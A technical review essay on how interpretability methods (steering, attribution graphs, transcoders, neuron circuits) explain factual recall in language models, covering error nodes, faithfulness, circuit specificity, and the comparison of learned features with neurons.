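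Copying was easier in this sense, but steering toward it did not always succeed more often than steering toward recall. When the passage came before the question, the peak rate of induced copying in Gemma was 3%, compared with 54% for recall. The two tests also used different passages. In the recall test, steering had to overcome a direct statement of the false fact, while the copying test used vague sentences such as "Official logs include the Americas entry", which do not mention the subject. Every prompt also included an instruction to copy the answer from the passage if it was there, which may have made recall harder to restore.

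Zhao and colleagues also found every method less effective at steering toward memory, even though they did not give that instruction. The asymmetry is therefore probably real, at least for models of this size, but Farahani and colleagues' multiples of 30 and 3 are a poor measure of its magnitude.

### The model's own switch, or a direction that works?

Successful steering doesn't show that a model normally chooses between sources in this way. Che and Li found that a feature can control refusal when strongly amplified and still have little measurable effect at its usual values. KPI is open to the same objection because it adds 0.9 to 1.5 times each feature's largest recorded activation, for at least eight features at once, which is far from anything the model would do by itself.

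Runs without steering give SpARE some support. From layer 19 onward in Llama 3 8B, a few dimensions of the residual stream stand out more when the model answers from the passage than when it answers from memory. Steering toward the passage at layer 15 produced the same pattern in the later layers, and steering toward memory weakened it. The pattern is only one summary statistic, so the steered activations could still be unusual in other ways. Steering toward memory also made the conflict between passage and memory harder to detect, which suggests that SpARE's features mix the signal that a conflict exists with the signal for which source the model uses.

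Minder and colleagues make the best case for having found a mechanism that the model itself uses. They trained their direction with activations from real prompts, and it also worked in a model they had not fine-tuned. They then compared several versions of Llama 3.1 8B without steering them. The better a version followed the instructions, the more its value along the direction differed between the two instructions (correlation 0.908). There is no reason to expect this pattern from a direction that merely happened to flip answers.

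This evidence mainly comes from prompts that contain an instruction. Without one, the model's answer might depend on other factors, such as the strength of the memory or the wording of the passage. If the same direction is involved, its value on prompts without an instruction should predict which source the model uses.

The vector in *To Copy or Not to Copy* probably represents relevance rather than a choice between sources, since it separates relevant from irrelevant sentences. Adding it may make the model treat the false answer as part of an unrelated remark. The model would then have nothing to copy, and its normal way of choosing between sources would not need to change. This would also explain why steering toward recall works at the false answer but not at the last token, where the information from the passage has already arrived.

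### What MLP layers and attention contribute

In a left-to-right model, a false answer in the prompt cannot affect lookups at earlier tokens. In "The capital of France is London", France comes before London, so the MLP layers at that first "France" do exactly what they would do if the sentence ended with "Paris". If they write France's attributes there, those attributes stay in place, and the model has to resolve the conflict at later tokens. The conflict therefore does not undermine the enrichment claim, but it complicates the extraction claim, because attention heads can now bring two different answers to the last token.

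The experiments support this account. The features in the KPI study increased attention to the answer in the passage. When Farahani and colleagues steered Gemma toward recall, attention to the false answer in the prompt fell in later layers, attention to the subject rose, and the memorised answer became more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, Minder and colleagues transferred a memorised answer from one prompt to another by copying only attention outputs. This fits the view that memorised answers also reach the last token through attention, but the experiment didn't copy MLP outputs, so it can't rule out that MLP layers at the last token contribute.

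The evidence about the MLP layers themselves is limited. When Farahani and colleagues steered the model toward recall, MLP outputs directly promoted the memorised answer only slightly more, and the increase was statistically weak. This is only weak evidence against the MLP account, because in that account the important MLP layers act at the subject and attention then carries the result forward.

It is also unclear why memory is so hard to restore if the attributes are still there. The model may look up France again when the name recurs in the question, and the passage may have altered this second lookup. If so, placing the question first should help, because the passage can no longer affect the lookup. This order helped in Gemma, where recall on PopQA peaked at 66% with the question first and 54% with the passage first, but it hurt in OLMo, where the corresponding peaks were 25% and 52%.

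A direct test of whether MLP layers supply the memorised answer and attention copies the one in the passage would be to cancel the MLP outputs at every mention of "France" while steering with Minder and colleagues' direction. If they do, the model should no longer answer "Paris" when steered toward memory but should still answer "London" when steered toward the passage.

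## Error terms, frozen attention and faithfulness

Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes to an attribution graph to make up for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. A graph for the Michael Jordan prompt therefore matches the original model's score for "basketball" exactly, even if its features explain little of the recall. The graph also treats the attention patterns as fixed, and its transcoders may compute the right output differently from the original layers.

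### When a fact comes out of an error node

Suppose a "basketball" feature gets most of its input from an error node at "Jordan" in layer 3. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what in the name caused layer 3 to output that node's vector. In one case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace the origin of the features that led to the refusal.

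That prompt was unlike most of the transcoder's training text. A rare name could cause similar trouble. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs tend to lack features for rarely mentioned entities, and transcoders probably do too. Part of the lookup of a minor player's sport could then pass through error nodes, so graphs are likely to be clearest for people as famous as Michael Jordan.

An error node still gives some information about the MLP account, because it belongs to a known layer and token. An edge from an error node at "Jordan" to "basketball" suggests that an MLP layer at the subject contributed to the answer, as the enrichment claim predicts, but it doesn't show what input triggered that contribution. This evidence is weak because the error is the layer's output minus the transcoder's. If the layer adds 2 to the score for "basketball" and the transcoder adds 3, the error node contributes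 −1, even though the layer supports the answer.

### How much influence starts in errors

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Both use the rescaled edges and influence values from pruning. Let $w_t$ be the influence of node $t$ on the output, with $w_t = 1$ for the output itself, and let $e_t$ be the share of the node's input that comes directly from error nodes. The completeness score is then the weighted average

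$$C = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

over all features and the output. The replacement score $R$ is the total influence of the tokens' initial vectors on the output. Only these vectors and the error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path begins at one or the other, and the share of influence that starts in errors is $1 - R$.

The earlier toy graph shows the difference, if its "Michael Jordan" feature gets all its input from the tokens.

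| Node | Influence on the output | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" feature | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| "basketball" feature | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Output | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Total | 2.6 | | 2.40 |

Completeness is $2.40 / 2.6 \approx 0.92$. The replacement score is only 0.80, because all of the tokens' influence passes through the "Michael Jordan" feature, and the remaining 0.20 starts at the error node.

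Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Each dictionary has 10 million features.

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement score | Influence that starts in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The two dictionaries account for almost the same share of the input to important nodes, but the per-layer graph loses far more influence to errors between the tokens and the answer. A likely reason is that its paths are longer. If each node on a path gets 80% of its input from tokens or features, a path of $n$ steps retains about $0.8^n$ of its influence. The average path lengths mentioned earlier, 2.3 and 3.7 steps, would give replacement scores of $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close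 to the measured ones. The lengths and scores come from different prompts, so this is only a rough check.

Per-layer transcoders suit the MLP account of recall better than cross-layer transcoders do, but they also leave more of the computation in error terms. On a test set of 260 prompts, switching to a cross-layer transcoder improved the scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

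Without the error terms, the replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token only about half the time. The test was demanding because an error in any layer can spoil the prediction and the team left out easy tokens. The replacement would probably match more often on ordinary text.

The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku is less accurate than the one for the 18-layer model. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5%, even though it used 235 active features per token instead of 88. The Dallas and Michael Batkin graphs therefore come from a poorer approximation than the Michael Jordan graph. Published examples also tend to come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well, so they are a poor guide to how often a model recalls facts along such readable paths.

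### What the errors contain

Errors could consist of features the dictionary has not learned yet, or of something that no larger dictionary would capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the two in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They studied residual-stream SAEs, not transcoders, so their findings apply to error nodes only by analogy.

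They tested how well a fixed matrix could predict the error from the original activation $x$. Missing features would produce predictable errors of this kind. Suppose the model represents a player along a direction $d$ of length 1, and the SAE has no feature for him. If $d$ overlaps little with other active directions, the reconstruction lacks the vector

$$(d \cdot x)\,d = (d\,d^{\top})\,x$$

which is a fixed matrix times the activation. If the SAE instead activates the wrong features, the error depends on thresholds and on what else is active, and a fixed matrix may not predict it.

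Engels and colleagues fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. It explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and less for wider SAEs. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part of the error stayed about constant when the SAEs got larger but the number of active features did not change. Larger SAEs therefore improved mainly by reducing the predictable part. In other layers, the unpredictable part shrank somewhat, though there were too few SAEs to be sure.

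If this pattern holds for transcoders, larger dictionaries should add features for lesser-known athletes but still leave some of the model's activity unexplained. Their errors may also remain large on the same names, because SAEs of different sizes had their largest errors on much the same tokens.

The unpredictable part seems to contain fewer missing features. New SAEs trained on each part of the error left 59% of the variance unexplained for the unpredictable part and 54% for the predictable part. Features from the unpredictable part also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. The differences are small, so the split does not cleanly separate missing features from the rest of the error.

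The team could do little to reduce the unpredictable part. A slower method of choosing feature activations reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Features from the preceding attention and MLP layers and the earlier residual stream did somewhat better, predicting 4% to 14% of the unpredictable part. They predicted only 6% to 10% of the whole error, so even if graphs could trace errors back in this way, most of each error would still have no known source.

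SAE errors matter for recall partly because they affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues found that restoring either part of the error improved Gemma 2 9B's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) examined an earlier finding that made SAE errors seem unusually harmful: replacing GPT-2 small's residual stream with an SAE reconstruction changed its predictions far more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. However, most random directions are unlike the differences between real activations. When Lee and Heimersheim moved the activation the same distance along the difference between two realistic activations, the effect was generally close to that of the SAE error, although it varied considerably between layers.

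Errors may also contain an intermediate step that appears in features only at later layers. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the residual-stream errors from the circuit destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a narrow group of features in the later middle layers fully repaired it. One proposed explanation is that the model spreads some features across several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer misses their early stages. Similarly, a "basketball" feature could seem to arise from an error node because earlier layers had built up the attribute in a form that the dictionary did not capture. However, the explanation was proposed for a grammar task, and the experiment did not test it on factual recall.

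### Why the last token attends to the subject

Because attribution graphs freeze attention, they can't show why the heads at "of" attend to "Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B next to "1945", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

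Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. Before a head turns its scores into attention weights, its score for an earlier token is

$$s = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the token that attends, $x_k$ is the residual stream at the earlier token, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues replace both vectors with their SAE reconstructions plus errors. Multiplying out gives

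$$s = \sum_{i,j} z_i\, z_j \left(d_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

where feature $i$ is active at the attending token and feature $j$ at the earlier one. Each term in the sum measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

In an invented example, one head's score for "Jordan" at the token "of" might have these parts:

| At "of" | At "Jordan" | Contribution |
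|---|---|---|
| "asks for a sport" feature | "athlete" feature | 2.4 |
| bias | "person's name" feature | 0.6 |
| all terms with errors | | 0.5 |

The total is 3.5. If the only other token with a significant score is "sport", at 2.0, the attention weight on "Jordan" is

$$\frac{e^{3.5}}{e^{3.5} + e^{2.0}} \approx 0.82$$

Without the first pair, the score falls to 1.1 and the weight to about 0.29. In this example, the question helps determine whether the head reads from the player's name. If the second row were the largest, the head would attend to names regardless of the question, like the subject heads Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8b.

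The same decomposition could help resolve whether a model's recognition of a name affects retrieval. Ferrando and colleagues found evidence that it does, but they used unusually strong steering. A list of feature pairs would show how much a known-entity feature contributes at its usual strength.

The method explains attention scores better than the final attention weights, because each token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. A head may attend to "Jordan" mainly because something lowers the other tokens' scores, and Kamath and colleagues can't yet find such effects automatically.

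On the World War II question, the relevant heads tended to attend to "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Steering these features at the different options supported this explanation. The question of recall then becomes how the model activates a "correct answer" feature at "1945". According to the graph, that feature gets some of its input from features that represent 1945 as the end of the war.

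Determining which heads carried a piece of information is also hard. If a model has 20 heads per layer, and information can pass through one of them or skip the layer, there are $21^5$, or about 4 million, routes across five layers, not counting possible stops at other tokens. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing SAE features between all layers, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. However, this makes edges through MLP layers nonlinear, whereas they are linear with transcoders. The new graphs therefore show more about extraction, but findings about the MLP lookup are harder to generalize across prompts.

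Freezing attention can also distort intervention experiments. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Suppressing the features that make heads attend to the first "Sally" stopped the model from repeating the name, but the researchers had to do this for 3% to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, probably because the frozen heads could no longer compensate. The suppression experiments on the Michael Jordan and Dallas prompts also used frozen attention, so they may overstate how much the models depend on the suppressed features.

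### The right output by another route

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP layer's output perfectly and still give a wrong explanation. Suppose the residual stream at "Jordan" has one direction for Michael Jordan and another for the Chicago Bulls, and that both always have an activation of 1 together in the training text. The original layer looks up his sport from his identity, while the transcoder has learned to infer it from his team:

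$$\text{layer: basketball} = 2 \times \text{Michael Jordan} \qquad \text{transcoder: basketball} = 2 \times \text{Chicago Bulls}$$

The transcoder and the layer both output 2 on every training example, so there is no error term to reveal that their mechanisms differ. The graph would show one attribute leading to another, although the model retrieves the sport directly from the entity. A researcher can detect the difference only by intervening. Removing the Bulls direction reduces the transcoder's output to 0 but leaves the layer's at 2. Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the original.

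They tested faithfulness by making the same change in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement model, then comparing the effects on later activations. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ whatever their lengths, so most of the error at that layer came from the direction of the effects rather than their size.

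The mismatch grew with each further layer, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is partly because the replacement model holds the normalization divisors fixed. An edge from "Michael Jordan" to a basketball feature in the next layer is therefore more reliable than the graph's prediction of what happens ten layers later. The largest dictionaries reconstructed the activations better than smaller ones but were slightly less faithful, so a smaller error term does not guarantee a better account of the mechanism.

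Even a faithful replacement can produce an incomplete graph, because by default the graph contains only active features. If the name "Jordan" completely suppresses a "football" feature, neither the feature nor its suppression appears, even if the suppression is why the model doesn't answer "football". Researchers can look for missing features by comparing two prompts. Anthropic's team found the "can't answer" features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the unknown Michael Batkin.

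### Consistency and specificity

A graph that is accurate for one prompt may be a poor guide to recall in general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits recur across examples of a task and whether they matter more for that task than for others. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, logic, identifying names in a sentence, and two sets of school science questions. None of the tasks is to recall one fact about a named entity.

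For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of the model by its estimated effect on the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and calculated

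$$\text{gap} = \text{drop from removing the task's own circuit} - \text{average drop from removing another task's circuit}$$

in percentage points of accuracy. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other circuits lowers it by 35 on average, the gap is 25.

Li and Subramani first did this for attention heads and whole MLP layers, then for single neurons. They estimated effects with relevance patching and a method based on integrated gradients.

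| Parts of the circuit | Median reuse, gradients (%) | Median reuse, relevance (%) | Gap, gradients (points) | Gap, relevance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6 | 78.4 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | 3.9 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and layers were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit damaged performance on a task almost as much as removing its own, because the circuits shared many MLP layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six circuits were MLP layers. The neuron circuits were much more specific but varied greatly from one example to the next.

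The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. For heads and layers, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by an average of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with integrated gradients, overlapped by 0.56.

The results for heads and layers are a reason for caution about evidence for the MLP account that comes from removing whole layers. If removing an MLP layer stops a model from recalling that Michael Jordan plays basketball, the layer may store the fact, or it may do something that every task needs. This objection applies less to the main experiments behind the account, because Meng, Geva and their colleagues intervened at the subject tokens instead of removing whole layers. Meng and colleagues also checked that their edits left facts about related subjects largely intact.

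Li and Subramani tested SAE features only in Gemma 2 2B and call this evidence preliminary. The feature circuits were slightly more consistent than the neuron circuits and about as specific. The gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, while the circuits of heads and layers showed no gap. They used SAE features rather than transcoder features, so their experiment is not a direct test of attribution graphs.

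Low reuse would also matter less for facts than for a task such as addition. If a model has separate features for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the circuits for recalling their sports should use different subject features and perhaps share only the features for basketball. But different wordings of the same question about Michael Jordan should activate many of the same features. If they don't, a graph of one wording can't show how the model recalls the fact in general.

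## Do learned features add anything to neurons?

Geva, Schuster and colleagues made the key-value claim about neurons, but researchers turned to sparse dictionaries because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute that reason in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage, and that a few hundred neurons can account for a behaviour about as well as a similar number of SAE features. If this also holds for factual recall, researchers could trace a fact through the model's own neurons, without the error terms a dictionary introduces.

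### A fairer test of neurons

Much earlier work used the MLP layer's output as its neuron baseline. That vector comes after the layer's second matrix, so each of its coordinates mixes contributions from all the neurons. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons themselves, before that matrix. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors lining up concepts with single neurons. Nothing similar favors lining them up with the output's coordinates. Switching from the output to the neurons by itself made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

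They also changed how they estimate a neuron's effect on the answer. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves the activation in steps from a baseline to its real value and averages the gradient along the way, which took ten backward passes in their set-up. Their alternative, relevance patching (RelP), takes one. It freezes the attention patterns and normalization divisors, as attribution graphs do, and also linearizes the neurons' nonlinear function. If $a_v$ is a neuron's activation and $m$ the score under study, the neuron's contribution is

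$$\mathrm{score}(v) = a_v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Llama's MLP layers need one more correction, because they are gated. Each neuron takes two readings of the input $x$ and multiplies them:

$$a_i = f(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_i^{\text{up}} \cdot x$$

RelP replaces $f(g_i)$ with $s\,g_i$, where $s$ is a constant taken from the original run. Suppose $s = 1$, $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, so the activation $s\,g\,u$ is 6. Multiplying $g$ and $u$ by their gradients credits 6 to each, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at this multiplication so that the credit adds up to 6.

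The main test used subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". For each of four sentence types, the team ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top ones on 40 others. They set every neuron outside the circuit $C$ to its average activation and measured how much of the right verb's lead survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

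Here $m(M)$ is the lead in the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the lead with all neurons averaged. If the lead is 4 in the intact model, 3.8 with the circuit alone and 0 with all neurons averaged, faithfulness is 0.95. The team then averaged only the circuit's neurons, which should eliminate the lead.

With about 200 neurons, the circuits came close to a perfect score on both tests and matched SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons at each token, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Neurons were also competitive with SAEs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

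The attention heads kept running in this test, so the 200 neurons account only for the MLP layers' part in the behaviour. Agreement is also an easier target than recall because it depends on one distinction, singular or plural, while a model that recalls athletes' sports has to tell thousands of names apart. The test sentences follow fixed templates, and Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits recur little across examples on more varied tasks.

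A small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret, either. One of the agreement neurons, in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages, but another, in layer 30, is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

### Twenty-three neurons for Dallas

To test neurons on recall, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept each neuron whose contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. From these, they picked by hand 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's Dallas graph.

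| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples of what they respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | "state" in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | contexts that mention capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | words ending in "un" |

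Neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes a word ending. The neurons may still identify the city or the answer as a group, but individually they fit the strict key-value claim poorly.

The team multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the new answers fitted the groups' labels. When the team suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. This result is striking for two neurons, and it agrees with the experiments on Claude. In the similar test in *ADAG*, however, "Austin" remained the top answer, so the outcome depends on how one forms and steers the groups.

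Selecting the neurons by hand weakens the evidence that the two models use the same circuit. The researchers knew the six categories from Claude, and the 23 neurons are only 9% of those that passed the threshold. The other 234 might carry out further steps, or the same steps in a way that is harder to interpret. Steering the six groups shows only that most of them affect the answer, whereas the agreement experiment tested whether a circuit was sufficient.

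The team also removed 12 neurons from all the circuits by hand because they appeared in every dataset and at many tokens, and so seemed to contribute nothing specific to the task. This is a sensible way to simplify a graph, but it leaves out units with a large measured effect on the answer. A neuron-based account can therefore be incomplete even though it has no reconstruction error.

One neuron in layer 23 had a consistent effect across the 50 questions. Its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling its activation between zero and twice the normal value switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the model gets from the state to its capital internally. The result is good evidence that a single neuron can play an interpretable part in recall, but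 a neuron that has this effect for Texas and most other states can't store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. It seems to detect that the question asks for a capital, and its role is closer to that of the "say a capital" features in Claude than to a stored fact.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons are often good units already, a transcoder may simply learn them again. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests this by comparing the weights of individual features and neurons. At high activations, a gated neuron responds mainly to one of two input directions:

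$$w^{\text{up}} + w^{\text{gate}} \quad \text{or} \quad w^{\text{up}} - w^{\text{gate}}$$

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the researchers treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They count a transcoder feature as a copy of a neuron if its encoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the input direction of either unit, and its decoder direction has a similarity also above 0.6 with the same neuron's output direction. For some analyses they use a threshold of 0.7.

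In most of the 13 open transcoders examined, the copies form a distinct cluster. The table covers six of the 13, with a threshold of 0.6. The first two figures are for the layer two thirds of the way through the model. The last two compare the first third of the layers with the last third, in attribution graphs pruned to the 25 most influential features per token.

| Model | Copies among all features (%) | Activations due to copies (%) | Copies in graphs, early layers (%) | Copies in graphs, late layers (%) |
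|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9 | 57.9 | 16 | 45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9 | 63.8 | 15 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6 | 73.7 | 16 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1 | 82.8 | 15 | 72 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3 | 56.6 | 27 | 46 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 | 57.7 | 22 | 53 |

Copies are a minority of the features but are active far more often than the rest. This helps explain why Templeton and colleagues found few close matches between features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, since their random sample gave a rare feature the same weight as a common one. (Their SAE was also trained on the residual stream and not on an MLP layer.)

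The share of activations that are copies varies with the layer and the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, it ranges from 14% to 59%, and is 34% for Llama 3.1 8B. In attribution graphs, copies are much rarer in the early layers of all six models, and in most Gemma models the late-layer share is highest just before the last token and falls towards the start of the prompt. The finding therefore applies least to the lookup, the most important step in the MLP account, which places it in early layers at the subject.

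A copy differs slightly from the neuron it matches. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy was active about a third as often as its neuron. Neurons are easiest to interpret at their highest activations. When the researchers gave a language model the strongest examples for two units and asked which unit a further example belonged to, the model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. With examples from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse with neurons. A copy may therefore be useful because it leaves out the neuron's weak, mixed activity, though a researcher could get much the same effect by keeping only the most active neurons at each token.

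### Are the other features real?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that copies may be the only part of a transcoder that consistently reflects the original layer. Part of the evidence comes from the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each output would respond to a tiny change in each input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's. The copies alone reached the same value, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Those features may therefore improve the reconstruction without being mechanistically faithful to the layer. However, the Jacobian covers only tiny changes, so this evidence may not apply to large ones, such as removing a player's name from the residual stream.

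The researchers also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points, reasoning that a feature that represents something in the model should appear both times. With 262,144 features and the TopK rule, about 20,400 features recurred, and 62% of those were copies of neurons. With JumpReLU, about 67,000 recurred, although the dictionary contained only about 13,000 copies. Most of the recurring features in that dictionary were therefore not copies of neurons, and the paper does not explain them. This exception is substantial because Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 use JumpReLU.

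A test on arithmetic is similarly ambiguous. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and setting these to zero lowered accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. A transcoder for that layer had 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream, and 63 of them were closely aligned with the neurons. The table shows the model's accuracy after these features are removed.

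| Features removed | Accuracy on addition (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3 |
| 63 closely aligned features | 75.2 |
| 24 other features | no noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6 |

Removing the 24 along with the 63 did far more damage than removing the 63 alone. The researchers regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training, but the 24 may carry some of the same information as the 63 and partly substitute for them. If so, testing the 24 separately would hide their role.

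Neurons also lose some of their advantage when a researcher keeps only a manageable number of them. Keeping only the most active ones introduces reconstruction error, which a layer with all its neurons doesn't have. The researchers found that Gemma 3 4B, reduced in this way, performed poorly until they trained a linear correction for its output. With the correction, its predictions were closer to the original model's than a transcoder's were, but it still reconstructed each layer's output less accurately than the transcoder did. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons, but transcoders trained with TopK did not.

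### A hundred capitals, two kinds of unit

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* makes the most direct comparison of learned features and neurons on factual recall. On its 100 questions about capitals, GPT-5 mini found a group for the right state or country in 97 of the transcoder graphs for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers then built a second set of graphs from the same model's neurons and gave them to GPT-5 mini with the same instructions. They collected example texts for the neurons from matching data and described each neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

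| Average per graph | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the graph | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Placed in a group | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed in a group | 21.6% | 60.2% |

The researchers conclude that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. The gap is somewhat inflated, because they deliberately kept more neurons than features, and lower-ranked units tend to be less relevant to the prompt. On 15 other graphs from the same study, GPT-5 mini grouped 54% of the top 50 transcoder features and 45% of the top 150. Those graphs cover different prompts, but they suggest that graph size explains only part of the gap.

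Some of the missing groups matter for recall. For the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph has a group for Vermont, while the neuron graph doesn't. For Wilmington, the neuron graph lacks the groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey, which are near the right state, Delaware. These are single examples, and the study doesn't report how many neuron graphs contain the right middle step, so there is no neuron figure to compare with the 97. But Arora and colleagues found two Texas neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Texas is mentioned far more often than Vermont, and Llama has more neurons than Gemma 2 2B, so either difference could explain why neurons turned up for Texas but not for Vermont.

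An ungrouped neuron may also do something useful that its description misses. The same study applied the method to transcoder features on about 200 addition problems. GPT-5 mini formed coherent groups, and another test matched a group's description to one of its features 87% of the time. But only 12 of 1,885 group descriptions mentioned a step in the arithmetic. Most mentioned only digits or other symbols in the prompt.

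The method works better on the Michael Jordan prompt. The 15 other graphs include this prompt in English, French and Spanish, and people had already grouped the graphs' features by hand. Both the hand-made groups and GPT-5 mini's groups include basketball as an intermediate step in all three languages. Across all 15 graphs, a language model picked a group's member out of ten candidates 66.6% of the time for the hand-made groups and 80.8% of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups of the top 50 features. So the transcoder groups are at least not just a product of one person's choices, though nobody has run the neuron version on this prompt.

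### Several neurons, one concept

The best argument for dictionaries is that a feature can combine neurons that are hard to interpret separately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives the example of translating the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons that each also respond to unrelated things, and it has no neuron dedicated to "red". The transcoder has cleaner features for "red", which combine two to four neurons.

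A simple calculation shows why mixing helps. Suppose each of $n$ neurons writes the direction for "red" plus one unrelated direction, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Their sum contains "red" $n$ times and each unrelated direction once, so the share of its squared length that belongs to "red" is

$$\frac{n^2}{n^2 + n} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

That is 50% for one neuron, 75% for three and 80% for four. Similarly, a neuron for Houston and one for various places in Texas could both contribute to a clean feature for Dallas.

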